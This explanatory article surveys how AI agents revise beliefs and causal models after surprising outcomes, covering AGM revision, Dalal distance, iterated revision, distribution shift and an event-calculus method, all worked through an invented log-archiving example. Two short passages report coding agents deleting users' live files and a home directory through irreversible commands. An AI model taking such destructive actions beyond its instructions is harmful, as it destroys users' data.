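# How agents should revise their causal models when actions have surprising outcomes

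## What an agent can change when an action surprises it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a warehouse robot or a language model with access to a computer's command line. To choose well, it needs a causal model, which represents the effects of its actions. When an action has an outcome the model didn't predict, the agent has to decide which of its beliefs was wrong, and the observation alone is rarely enough to tell. Logicians have studied this problem since the 1980s as "belief change". Economists study it in agents who consider a set of models that doesn't include the true one, and engineers face it whenever a machine trained in one setting is used in another.

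### The empty archive

In an invented example, an agent looks after twelve web servers whose disks are filling up. Its task is to move log files older than ninety days into a new archive folder, one server at a time, using a short script that has worked on other machines. On the first server, the script finishes without an error, but when the agent lists the archive folder to check the result, the folder is empty.

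At least five explanations fit:

- The server held no old log files, perhaps because somebody cleaned it last week. The agent was wrong about the starting state.
- Another process, such as a nightly clean-up job, emptied the archive between the move and the check. The agent missed an event.
- The script now deletes files instead of moving them, because a colleague edited it or an upgrade changed the meaning of one of its options. The agent is wrong about how the action works.
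- The files are in the archive, but the listing is a stale copy from a minute ago. The observation is at fault.
- The script normally works and this time it did not, say because a network connection dropped. The agent's beliefs about the script can stand, provided they allowed for the odd failure.

All five lead to the same empty listing, but they have different consequences for the other eleven servers. Nothing is wrong if the listing was stale, but if the script deletes files, or a clean-up job empties every new archive, continuing will destroy more logs.

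How many of these explanations a theory allows depends on what it holds fixed. Hunter and Delgrande (2014), in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, allow only two sources of an erroneous belief, a wrong initial belief and a hidden action by someone or something else, because they assume that the agent knows every effect of its actions and that those effects never fail. Claßen and Delgrande, in *An Account of Intensional and Extensional Actions, and its Application to Belief*, drop that assumption. In their account, an action may have an unmet precondition, fail for no known reason or have an outcome that nobody could predict, and a sensor may briefly give a false reading. But they formalise only temporary faults and leave to future work devices that misbehave in a lasting and predictable way, such as a script that now deletes files.

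Claßen and Delgrande also point out a problem with the standard logical treatment, which assumes that any action the agent performs was possible. Their example is a robot arm with an electromagnet. The agent knows that the arm is down and that an iron object lies nearby, but not whether the current is on. It performs a pickup without looking at the result. The standard theory discards every possible world in which the pickup could not have worked, so the agent concludes that the current is on and that it has lifted the object. Similarly, an agent that never checked the archive would conclude from its own command that there had been old logs to move. They fix this by letting an action with an unmet precondition change nothing.

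### Forms of causal model

Causal models come in several notations, and the choice of notation affects which mistakes an agent can represent at all. The oldest form in artificial intelligence is the action law, a general statement of when an action is possible and what it changes. The facts that can change over time, such as whether a file is in the archive, are fluents. In one simple action language that Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, the law for the script would read:

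if Old(f) then move causes InArchive(f)

Fluents that the law does not mention keep their values. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues note that the person writing the law can choose how to handle cases where there is nothing to act on. A law for "delete file F" can make the action impossible when F does not exist, or possible but without effect. For the log script, this choice determines whether an empty archive is a surprise. If the script can run only where old files exist, an empty archive contradicts the model. If it can run anyway, an empty archive is one of the expected results, although it may still conflict with what the agent believed about this server.

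The second form consists of structural equations. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, divide the variables that describe a situation into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, each of which has an equation giving its value in terms of the others. An action is an intervention: it replaces the equation for one variable with a constant and leaves the remaining equations alone. For the archive:

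Archive = F(Move, OldFiles, OtherProcess), with the intervention Move ← 1

Others write do(Move = 1) for the same thing. The notation distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. If a scheduler runs the script whenever the disk is nearly full, seeing the script run is evidence that the disk is nearly full, but making it run is not.

Halpern and colleagues separate uncertainty about the equations from uncertainty about the context, meaning the values of the exogenous variables. The equations describe what the script does, while the context varies from one occasion to the next and includes whether a clean-up job interfered. They assume that the true equations never change. Their agent can therefore discover that it was always wrong about the script, but the framework has no direct way to express that the script worked until Tuesday and then stopped working.

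The third form is a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s:

p(s′ | s, a)

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from trial and reward, a neural network often estimates these probabilities from recorded experience. Researchers call this network a world model. It can capture regularities that nobody has written down, but it contains no separate sentence about the script for an agent to replace.

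### What counts as a surprise

An observation can surprise an agent either by contradicting its model or by being very improbable under it. Which of these happens depends on the model as well as the event. Suppose an agent shuts down a computer and then finds it still on. If the agent's law for shutting down lists "off" as the only outcome, the agent has to give up some belief. If the law lists both "on" and "off", the agent has nothing to correct. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues also give a probabilistic version, in which the computer stays on one time in ten. The agent should then be mildly surprised, but no logical rule determines whether it should change its mind.

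Both ideas have a long history. *Belief revision and incongruity* (2023) traces one measure to the English economist Shackle, who in 1961 equated how surprising an event is with how impossible it is. It also cites later work that defines surprise as an inconsistency with what the agent expected or knew, which forces the agent to revise its beliefs. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers mostly prefer probabilities, but they do not agree on a formula. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares eighteen definitions. The best known is Shannon surprise, the negative logarithm of the observation's probability, which is about 3.3 bits for the computer that stays on. Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changes the agent's beliefs.

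Another measure in their list, the Bayes factor surprise, is the most relevant to an agent trying to tell whether its environment has changed. It divides the probability of the observation under a fresh start, as if the environment had just changed, by its probability under the agent's current beliefs. The result can differ greatly from Shannon surprise. Any particular set of winning lottery numbers is very improbable, so its Shannon surprise is high. But the same numbers would be about as improbable if someone had replaced the machine overnight, so the ratio stays near one and the draw is no evidence of a change. A low probability alone is therefore a poor reason to revise an action law, unless some rival account would have made the observation more likely.

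The most extreme surprise is a contradiction, an observation that has probability zero under every model the agent believes in. Bayes' rule cannot update on it because that would require dividing by zero. Halpern and colleagues call such evidence inexplicable and give their agent fallback beliefs in advance.

### Revision and update

Logicians distinguish two ways of taking in new information. Revision corrects mistaken beliefs about a world that has not changed, while update changes beliefs because the world has changed. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of a basket that holds either an apple or a banana. If the agent learns that the basket never held a banana, it revises its beliefs and concludes that the basket holds an apple. If it learns that someone has just taken out any banana there was, it updates its beliefs and concludes that the basket holds an apple or nothing.

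In the case of the logs, revision would lead the agent to suspect that it was wrong about the starting state, while update would lead it to suspect that it missed an event. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* describes a revising agent as looking for beliefs to discard, and an updating agent as looking for changes in the world that would explain what it now observes. The paper shows that update, in its classic form, amounts to preferring histories in which abnormal events happen as late as possible. An agent that followed this rule would suspect that something had just happened to the archive before it suspected a mistake about which logs existed last week, even though nothing about servers makes the recent event a better guess.

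Friedman and Halpern also argue that the usual contrast between static and changing worlds is somewhat misleading, because revision needs propositions whose truth values do not change. For example, "the archive is empty" can be true at noon and false at one o'clock, but the truth value of "the archive was empty at noon" stays the same. If the agent puts a time on every belief, it can compare a wrong starting state and a missed event as explanations for a surprise in very nearly a single revision.

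An agent that acts and then observes the result will usually need both operations, and their order matters. Hunter and Delgrande describe an agent that dips what it believes is litmus paper into a beaker of unknown liquid. The paper stays white. The natural conclusion is that it was never litmus paper, so the agent has to use the observation to revise its beliefs about the time before the dip, then work out the effects of the dip again. It does not revise the law that litmus paper changes colour in acid or base. Treating that law as fixed is reasonable, but it is a much bigger assumption to treat a script's behaviour as fixed when anybody in the company can edit it.

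### When the environment has shifted

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was built or trained on and those it now faces. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) breaks each step of an agent's interaction with its environment into parts, and counts a shift only when the mechanism behind at least one part has changed. The parts are the initial state, how states produce observations, how the agent's policy turns into executed actions, the transition from one state to the next, and the reward. For example, there is no shift while obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, however much the scene varies, but there is one if they start moving two cells per step.

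Several of the explanations for the empty archive are shifts in this sense. A server without old logs differs in its initial state from the machines where the script worked, a new caching system changes the observations, and an edited script changes the transitions. A chance failure involves no shift, because the risk was there from the start. Inferring from data which part changed is much harder, and Wibowo and colleagues leave it as an open problem. In one of their examples, observation alone cannot reveal the change. An agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability only 0.3, but the camera now shows a mirror image. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both periods. It can notice a difference only when it moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

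Faulty observation has received less attention than it deserves as a possible cause of surprising outcomes. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for their survey tests a change in the observation mechanism. However, *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for comparing methods, includes delays in sensing and in carrying out actions among its shifts. A stale directory listing is an example of a sensing delay.

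*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) treats shifts as interventions on the process that generates an agent's data. It proves that any agent that stays close to the best achievable performance across a large enough set of these shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of that process. The theorem covers tasks in which the agent's decision has no effect on the environment, such as classifying images, so it does not apply to moving files. It also concerns policies matched to each shift, and does not address how an agent would find out which shift it faces.

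After a shift, an agent's action law may be wrong, and the obvious way to find out is to perform the action again. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) describes a life cycle in which an action begins as functional, becomes suspect when it starts to fail, and is deprecated after repeated failures. Counting failures is a sensible way to tell bad luck from a changed action when failures do little harm, but each failure of the log script could lose a server's worth of logs.

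Sometimes an agent's first mistake does serious damage before the agent can learn from it. In September 2026, InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something") relayed a developer's account of an accident with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent was rebuilding a test copy of the developer's files, under instructions to leave the originals alone. The copy contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the live files. While clearing up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files in less than two minutes, 48,218 of them from the live environment. The rule that deleting a folder in the copy affects only the copy holds for ordinary folders but fails for pointers, and the task gave the agent no chance to discover this harmlessly first.

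### What to believe and what to do next

The literature contains three main answers to how an agent should respond to a surprise. The first is minimal change, which means the agent's new beliefs should differ as little as possible from its old ones, by some stated measure. For instance, it might give up one fact about the server and keep every action law. The second is to adopt the most plausible explanation. This requires a plausibility ordering, which ranks possible worlds or models from most to least believable, with or without probabilities. The third is deference, which means letting a human decide or advise.

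Claßen and Delgrande show how an agent can rank possibilities without using probabilities. An agent with no prior view checks three times whether a light is on, and its sensor reports off, on, on. Each possibility gets one point for every temporary sensor error it requires, and the agent believes the one with fewer points. After the first report, it believes that the light is off. After the second, both possibilities require one error, so it has no opinion. After the third, "on" requires one error and "off" requires two, so the agent believes that the light is on and that its first reading was wrong.

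Deference is mainly a rule about action, so an agent can combine it with either minimal change or plausibility, which are rules about belief. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it to undo an error. The mistaken belief became a disaster only because the agent acted on it with an irreversible command. The agent with the empty archive can safely list the folder again, which moves nothing, even if it has no idea what happened. It can also conclude that the first server had no old logs and still wait until somebody has read the script before running it on the second.

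## Changing beliefs as little as possible

*Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) introduces the problem with a database that contains four beliefs: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white, but it turns out to be black. The owner of the database has to give up at least one of the four beliefs, and logic does not determine which. If the owner gives up the belief that all European swans are white, they still have to choose a weaker belief to keep, such as "all European swans except this one are white" or "all European swans except some of the Swedish ones are white". An agent that stops believing that its script moves old log files has the same choice, because it could make an exception for one server or for every server with the latest upgrade.

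The traditional advice is to change as little as possible. Gärdenfors argues that information takes effort to acquire, so an agent should not discard it needlessly. An action law may summarise hundreds of trials, and one odd directory listing is weak grounds for discarding it. Predictability is another reason. Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, wants revision to be reproducible, so that the old beliefs and the new information alone determine the result. The people responsible for an agent that revised this way could work out in advance what it would believe after a given surprise.

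### The AGM postulates

In 1985 Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published a set of conditions for rational revision, which logicians call the AGM postulates after their initials. The theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences K that includes everything those sentences imply. K + φ is the result of adding a new sentence φ and drawing all the consequences, even contradictory ones. K ∗ φ is the result of revising K by φ. In plain words, the eight postulates are:

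- The revised beliefs include all their own logical consequences.
- The agent accepts the new information: φ ∈ K ∗ φ.
- Revision adds nothing that simple addition would not: K ∗ φ ⊆ K + φ.
- If the new information does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all: if ¬φ ∉ K, then K + φ ⊆ K ∗ φ.
- The revised beliefs are consistent, unless φ contradicts itself.
- Wording makes no difference, so logically equivalent sentences have the same effect.
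- The last two postulates cover learning φ and ψ together. If ψ is compatible with K ∗ φ, the agent can revise by φ and then simply add ψ: K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) = (K ∗ φ) + ψ.

Requiring the agent to accept whatever it learns is a strong requirement, because once it has accepted "the archive is empty", it can no longer suspect that the listing was stale. One remedy is to give it a weaker sentence, "the listing shows no files". Another is to let it reject some information, as in the models of "non-prioritized" change that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* mentions.

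### Closest worlds

The postulates constrain K ∗ φ without giving a way to compute it. Grove in 1988, and Katsuno and Mendelzon in the early 1990s, supplied one using possible worlds. A possible world settles every basic fact as true or false. The agent ranks all the worlds, with those that fit its current beliefs in front and every other world somewhere behind them. When it learns φ, it keeps the frontmost worlds in which φ is true:

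K ∗ φ = min(φ, ≤K)

Here ≤K is the ranking that goes with K. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that every ranking of this kind produces a revision satisfying all eight postulates, and that every revision satisfying them comes from such a ranking. Logicians usually call the worlds ranked first the "closest" to what the agent believed, but the same ranking can express how plausible the agent finds each world. The theorem does not specify how the other worlds are ordered.

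Dalal fills this gap by measuring the distance between two worlds as the number of basic facts on which they differ. The agent starts from the worlds it believes possible and considers every world that differs from one of them in one fact, then in two, and so on, until some world fits the new information.

Suppose the agent with the log servers believes three things: the first server held old logs, the script moves files, and no other process touched the archive. If all three were true, the archive would have files in it. The archive is empty, so at least one is false, which leaves seven of the eight possible worlds. Three of them differ from the agent's beliefs in one fact, three in two facts, and one in all three. Dalal's rule keeps the worlds that differ in the fewest facts, which are the first three. The agent then believes that exactly one of its original beliefs was false, but has no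 opinion about which.

That result is less cautious than it looks. Suppose the agent now learns from old records that the server never held any old logs. This fits its revised beliefs, so it adds the fact and concludes that the script works. But it has not tested the script. It has ruled out a second fault only because it assumes as few faults as possible. Dalal describes the same behaviour in the diagnosis of broken devices. If one explanation blames a single component and another blames three different ones, his rule reports only the first explanation, whereas an earlier method by Reiter reports both.

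Dalal also compares the rule with four earlier methods, using a database that stores two facts as a single conjunction and then learns that at least one is false. All four methods keep only the new information, so they allow for both facts being false. Dalal considers this a flaw because they lose more old knowledge. But for an agent about to run a script on eleven more servers, losing confidence in the script would be safer.

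The count also depends on how the programmer divides the world into facts. Suppose the programmer had used a separate fact for each log file, and the agent expected forty of them. Explaining the empty archive by the absence of old logs would then take forty changes, while explaining it by a script that deletes files would still take one. The agent would remain certain that the logs had existed and would blame either the script or another process, even though the server itself is the same. "Minimal" change therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses the facts and a way to measure changes in them.

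### One ranking or many

Katsuno and Mendelzon also described update, the operation for a world that has changed, in terms of closeness. Revision uses one ranking for the agent's whole state of belief and picks the closest worlds overall. Update takes each world the agent considers possible, finds the worlds closest to that one in which the new information is true, and collects the results:

K ⋄ φ = the union, over every world w in K, of the φ-worlds closest to w

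In the basket example, the agent considers two worlds possible, one with an apple and one with a banana, and then learns that there is no banana. Revision keeps the apple world and drops the banana world. Update also keeps the apple world, but turns the banana world into one with an empty basket. Because update gives every world the agent considered possible at least one successor, the agent can never learn from update alone that one of its old possibilities was wrong.

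The postulates for update have less authority than those for revision. In *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, Herzig and Rifi found that most of the ten concrete update operations they examined violate most of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. They argue that all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable. According to Friedman and Halpern, neither revision nor update, as originally defined, can handle irreversible changes such as a broken vase. A deleted log with no backup is another such change.

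### The litmus paper

After a surprising outcome, an agent that revises only its beliefs about the present can end up believing something impossible. Hunter and Delgrande show this by working through their litmus-paper example with four basic facts: Litmus, Acid, Red and Blue. Writing each world as the set of facts true in it, the agent's starting beliefs κ contain two worlds, because it is sure of the paper and unsure of the liquid:

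κ = { {Litmus}, {Litmus, Acid} }

Dipping turns litmus paper red in an acid and blue in a base, and has no effect on ordinary paper. For an action with known effects, update simply carries each world forward:

κ ⋄ dip = { {Litmus, Blue}, {Litmus, Red, Acid} }

The agent now sees white paper, which contradicts both worlds it expected. Four worlds fit this observation, since the paper may be ordinary or litmus and the liquid may be an acid or a base. If the agent revises its current beliefs by Dalal's distance, the closest are {Litmus} and {Litmus, Acid}. Each differs from one of the expected worlds only in the colour, whereas the worlds with ordinary paper differ from both in at least two facts. So the agent concludes that it is holding white litmus paper that it has just dipped, which is impossible under its own action law.

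Hunter and Delgrande avoid this by reasoning backwards before going forwards. The agent first finds every starting world from which dipping would lead to white paper. There are two, the empty set ∅ (ordinary paper, a base) and {Acid} (ordinary paper, an acid). It revises its starting beliefs by these two worlds, each of which is one change away from what it believed. It then applies the effects of dipping again, which leave ordinary paper alone:

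(κ ∗ {∅, {Acid}}) ⋄ dip = { ∅, {Acid} }

The agent now believes that the paper was never litmus paper, and it still has no opinion about the liquid. In general, if α⁻¹(A) is the set of starting worlds from which action A leads to observation α, the final beliefs are (κ ∗ α⁻¹(A)) ⋄ A. Whatever distance the agent uses, its final beliefs include only states that its actions could have produced.

This guarantee depends on the action laws being right. Suppose the agent lists forty old logs on a server, runs the script and finds the archive empty. If its law for the script is fixed and nothing else can happen, no starting world fits both observations. Hunter and Delgrande's method then discards the less reliable one. For ease of exposition, they treat the more recent observation as more reliable, though they note that others have criticised this convention. The agent would decide that the server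 never held the logs it had just listed. If the script now deletes files, the agent could reach the same conclusion on all twelve servers, destroying the logs on each. Ranking the earlier observation as more reliable would only make the agent distrust the second listing instead. Methods that allow but penalise adding events to the record could attribute the missing logs to a clean-up job, but no method that holds the action laws fixed can attribute them to the script.

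Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues, in *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, get the same protection against impossible states by ranking whole histories. Each possible starting situation has a plausibility number that stays the same through every later action. Sensing removes the histories that conflict with the sensor reading, and the agent believes whatever holds in the most plausible ones that remain. In their example, an agent thinks the light in the next room is off, walks in and finds it on. It remembers believing that the light was off and concludes that it was mistaken. If one of its own actions had changed the light, it would conclude that its old belief had been correct at the time. The agent's records could therefore show whether it had corrected an error or noticed a change. Here too, the effects of actions are fixed.

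### When surprises keep coming

The AGM postulates place very few constraints on how an agent revises its beliefs after a second surprise. Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, explain that the closest-worlds construction gives the agent new beliefs but no new ranking of worlds by plausibility, which it needs for the next revision. In 1997 Darwiche and Pearl proposed conditions for the new ranking, which many revision rules satisfy. When the agent learns φ, the worlds where φ is true keep their order among themselves, and so do the worlds where φ is false. A world where φ is true never becomes less plausible relative to one where φ is false.

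*Sequences of Revisions* (Boutilier, 1992) defined natural revision, the most conservative method. It moves the closest φ-worlds to the front and leaves the rest of the ranking alone, so the ranking itself changes as little as possible. Darwiche and Pearl objected that this can discard beliefs the agent should keep. Suppose an agent sees a strange animal, takes it for a bird, and then sees as it comes nearer that it is red. If an expert then says that the animal is not a bird, the agent should surely still believe that it is red.

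Under natural revision, the agent does not keep its belief about the colour. After the first observation, it ranks the two bird worlds (red and not red) as more plausible than the two non-bird worlds, which are tied. Seeing red moves only the red-bird world to the top and leaves the non-bird worlds tied. When the expert rules out birds, those two tied worlds become the most plausible, so the agent has no opinion about the colour. In the same way, an agent that believed its script worked, read that a disk was 40% full and then learned that the script was broken could lose its opinion about the disk.

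Lexicographic revision, at the other extreme, moves every φ-world ahead of every world where φ is false. Seeing red therefore puts the red non-bird ahead of the non-red one, and the agent keeps its belief about the colour. But Booth and Meyer show that this can give too much weight to recent information. Suppose a visitor to a wildlife park sees a distant red animal, and a local then says that if it is red, it must be a bird. The animal comes closer and is clearly not a bird. Under lexicographic revision, the visitor concludes that the animal was not red, because the local's remark came after the sighting and so gets more weight. Booth and Meyer propose a compromise called restrained revision, which moves the closest φ-worlds to the front, as natural revision does, and then breaks the remaining ties in favour of φ.

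Restrained revision handles both animals correctly, but it does no better than its rivals on some other cases. Rott's *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* describes someone who believes that Barney is French or Flemish, then learns that he is not French, and later that he is not Flemish. In Darwiche and Pearl's murder case, a detective thinks that exactly one of John and Mary is guilty, then gets persuasive evidence against John, and later against Mary. *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (Liberatore 2023) describes Bruno, whose cat has escaped at a railway station. He sees something like a cat under a pickup truck outside and thinks it is his, until a station employee reports that his cat is indoors. The table shows each rule's result for an agent that starts with no opinions.

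| What the agent learns, in order | Question | Expected answer | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a bird; it is red; it is not a bird | Is it red? | Yes | No opinion | Yes | Yes |
| It is red; if red, it is a bird; it is not a bird | Is it red? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Barney is French or Flemish; not French; not Flemish | Is he French? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
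| Exactly one of John and Mary is guilty; John is; Mary is | Is John guilty? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bruno's cat is outside; a cat is under the truck; Bruno's cat is not outside | Is a cat under the truck? | No opinion | No opinion | Yes | Yes |

No rule gets all five right. The expected answers are only intuitions, and Booth and Meyer dispute the one about the murder because it assumes that later evidence always counts for more. But Liberatore shows that no rule can get every case right if it receives only the sentences to be believed. If Bruno had heard meowing instead of seeing a shape, he should go on believing that he heard it, wherever his cat is. Both versions have the same form (believe x, believe y, believe not-x), but Bruno should keep y in the meowing version and drop it in the original.

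Liberatore's solution is to record what each new belief depends on. The meowing holds in all conditions, while "that is a cat" holds only if Bruno's cat is outside. Natural revision treats everything the agent learns as though it depended on current beliefs. That works for the shape under the truck but not for the sound. An agent on a server could mark its beliefs similarly. "The listing shows no files" does not depend on how the script works, but "this server had no old logs" does if the agent inferred it from the empty archive. If the agent later learns that the script deletes files, it should keep the first belief and drop the second.

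Researchers have not settled on a rule for iterated belief revision. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019), in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, found no fully satisfactory solution within the classical AGM framework, and called Darwiche and Pearl's approach dominant despite well-documented shortcomings. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) compares more rules by what they enable an agent to do, and proves that each rule provides some, but not all, of the abilities considered.

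### Rott's objection

Rott argues that AGM theory is not a theory of minimal change, although textbooks and papers, including his own earlier writing, routinely describe it as one. He grants that an agent must accept the new information, stay consistent and believe the consequences of its beliefs. Within those limits, he says, the theory does not make the agent keep as much as possible of what it already believed.

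Rott first considers a measure on which one change is smaller than another only if everything it alters is also altered by the other. Suppose an agent believes that the archive has files and that the disk is healthy, and then learns that the archive is empty. Dropping the belief about the disk removes a belief the agent could have kept, but keeping it adds a new belief, "the archive is empty and the disk is healthy", which the agent could have avoided. Each option therefore involves a change that the other does not, so neither is smaller. Rott proves that this happens with any two candidate sets of revised beliefs whenever the new information contradicts the old, which makes every candidate minimal on this measure.

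An agent could pick any of the candidates, or it could keep only what they all have in common. If it did the second, it would forget everything except the new information and its consequences. This second rule satisfies the AGM postulates, and Dalal gives it as a trivial example of one that does. In terms of worlds, it ranks all those outside the agent's current beliefs on a single level. An agent that lost its whole model of the servers by this rule after one unexpected listing would still be rational by AGM standards.

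Rott argues that closeness is an interpretation of the ranking in the representation theorem and not part of the mathematics, so defenders of minimal change cannot support their view by saying that the agent moves to the "closest" worlds. One could equally reverse the ranking and say that the agent moves to the farthest worlds. The related idea that an agent gives up its least entrenched beliefs, those it is most willing to lose, also fails in some cases. In Rott's example, an agent believes q and, more firmly, "if q then not p". When it learns p, it must give up one of these beliefs. The standard construction keeps q and drops the firmer belief, because q follows from p and a third belief, "if p then q", which is firmer still.

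Counting only the true beliefs an agent loses does not help. Suppose last night's backup ran, but the agent wrongly believed that the archive had files. It then also believed the true sentence "the archive has files or last night's backup ran". Once it learns that the archive is empty, it must either give up that sentence or start believing that the backup ran, for which it may have no evidence. Rott proves that correcting a false belief always makes an agent lose some true ones, unless it learns every truth at once. A rule that minimised this loss would force the agent to take a view on every question it could express.

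Rott criticizes the usual account of what AGM theory rests on, and he takes no position on whether agents ought to be conservative. The arguments for keeping hard-won knowledge still hold, but they don't settle whether, for the agent with the empty archive, a changed script is a smaller departure from its beliefs than a server without old logs. Whoever builds the agent has to decide that from what they know about scripts and servers.

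## Revising the history while keeping the causal laws: the event calculus

An agent that can correct only its starting beliefs has to explain every surprise by a mistake about how things began. To consider that it missed an event, or recorded one that never happened, it needs a record of events that it can edit. The event calculus, a logic Kowalski and Sergot proposed in 1986, contains such a record. Tsampanaki, Flouris and Patkos use this logic in *Steps Towards Commonsense-Driven Belief Revision in the Event Calculus* (*Proceedings of the Thirteenth International Symposium on Commonsense Reasoning*, 2018) to describe an agent that, after a surprise, may revise its beliefs about the starting state and about which events happened, but not its action laws.

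### The discrete event calculus

The event calculus deals with events, fluents and timepoints. In the discrete version, timepoints are whole numbers. Four predicates do most of the work:

- HoldsAt(f, t): fluent f is true at time t.
- Happens(e, t): event e occurs at time t.
- Initiates(e, f, t): if e occurs at t, f is true at the next timepoint.
- Terminates(e, f, t): if e occurs at t, f is false at the next timepoint.

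Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP*, divide a problem into general axioms that apply to every domain, causal laws for the domain in question, and a narrative of what happened and what somebody observed. Two of the general axioms connect events to their effects:

Happens(e, t) ∧ Initiates(e, f, t) → HoldsAt(f, t+1)

Happens(e, t) ∧ Terminates(e, f, t) → ¬HoldsAt(f, t+1)

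Two other axioms express inertia. A true fluent stays true unless an event terminates it, and a false one stays false unless an event initiates it. A gun loaded at noon is therefore still loaded at one o'clock if nothing has unloaded it. The full calculus also lets events release a fluent from inertia, so that the height of a falling object can change continuously, but Tsampanaki and colleagues leave out such releases.

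An agent can use inertia to make predictions only if it assumes that it knows about every event. Lee and Palla's *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus in the General Theory* (2014) describes the usual way to encode this assumption, which is to minimise unexpected events and unexpected effects. The agent then treats any event missing from the narrative as one that did not happen, so a single unrecorded event can falsify its conclusions.

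The event calculus already handles update. An agent that learns of a new event adds it to the narrative and works out the consequences. But the event calculus lacked a way to deal with an observation that contradicts the agent's predictions. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief change, classifies replanning after a failure as update and sensing as revision. An agent that sees an unexpected result of its own action can't easily apply this division, because it doesn't yet know whether the world changed (update) or its beliefs were wrong (revision). The event calculus avoids this choice because it attaches a time to every fact.

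### What the agent may rewrite

Tsampanaki and colleagues divide the agent's knowledge base, Φ, into five parts:

Φ = DEC ∧ Σ ∧ Γ₀ ∧ Δ ∧ Ω

DEC contains the general axioms, and Σ contains the causal laws of the domain. Γ₀ gives the truth value of every fluent at time 0. Δ is the narrative, a list of events with their times. Ω contains the axioms that different names refer to different things.

The example is the Yale shooting scenario, a standard test case in the logic of action, in which somebody fires a loaded gun at a living turkey. Σ contains three causal laws: loading makes the gun loaded, shooting a loaded gun unloads it, and shooting a loaded gun kills the turkey. Shooting an empty gun has no effect. At time 0 the turkey is alive and the gun is loaded, and the narrative contains one event, Happens(Shoot, 1). It follows that the turkey is dead from time 2 onward, but at time 3 the observer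 sees it walking.

An observation at time T, written Γ^T, gives the values of some fluents at that time. The agent looks for revision candidates, which are knowledge bases that satisfy four conditions:

- DEC, Σ and Ω are the same as before.
- The narrative is unchanged after time T.
- The knowledge base is consistent.
- It implies the new observation.

The last two come from Dalal and the AGM postulates. Tsampanaki and colleagues add the first two for the event calculus, and call the first the persistence of background knowledge. The second prevents the agent from using an observation about one time to add events at a later time.

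The agent then selects among the candidates by minimal change. Tsampanaki and colleagues consider minimal change often subjective and dependent on the domain, so they make it a separate component, a preference relation that a designer can replace. The agent adopts the most preferred candidate. If several tie, it believes that one of them is true without choosing which. If there are no candidates, it changes nothing.

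The definition requires a candidate to imply the newest observation but not earlier ones. If the agent saw a cartridge in the chamber at time 0, "loaded at time 0" goes into Γ₀, where the agent may revise it like anything else. Observations can report only fluents, so the agent cannot enter "I heard the shot" as evidence that the shot happened unless a programmer has added a fluent for the noise.

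### Counting the changes

To compare candidates, Tsampanaki and colleagues count how much each one alters the old history up to the time of the observation:

cost = w_MK · |MK| + w_NE · |NE| + w_LE · |LE|

MK is the set of modified facts, with a separate entry for each timepoint at which a fluent changes value. NE contains the events the agent has to add to the narrative, and LE contains those it has to remove. In the example, the weights are 1 for a modified fact and 2 for an added or removed event.

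Two explanations matter here: either nobody fired, or the gun was not loaded. The table gives the values at times 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| History | Loaded | Alive | Modified facts | Removed events | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original beliefs | yes, yes, no, no | yes, yes, no, no | | | |
| No shot was fired | yes, yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes, yes | 4 | 1 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| The gun was not loaded | no, no, no, no | yes, yes, yes, yes | 4 | 0 | 4 |

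The agent therefore concludes that the gun was not loaded. Both histories change four facts, so the agent's choice between them depends only on the weight on the removed event.

Tsampanaki and colleagues implemented the method in answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and constraints and a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy them. The program first derives what the agent believes about every timepoint and checks whether the observation conflicts with those beliefs. If it does, the program generates every combination of starting facts and events, discards those that break a law or contradict the observation, and returns whichever has the lowest total penalty. Each additional fluent or type of event at least doubles the number of combinations. *A Commonsense-Driven Model of Belief Revision for Dynamic Domains* (Tsampanaki, 2017), a master's thesis that extends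 the method, shortens the search by first leaving out fluents and events that cannot affect the observed fluent.

### The answer depends on the clock

The published example has the shot at time 1. Suppose it takes place at time s instead, and the observer again looks two steps later. The same formula then gives:

no shot: 2 (Loaded) + 2 (Alive) + 2 (removed event) = 6

not loaded: (s + 1) (Loaded) + 2 (Alive) = s + 3

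For a shot at time 1 or 2, the agent still concludes that the gun was not loaded. At time 3, "not loaded" and "no shot" score equally. From time 4 onwards, "no shot" scores better, so the agent concludes that nobody fired.

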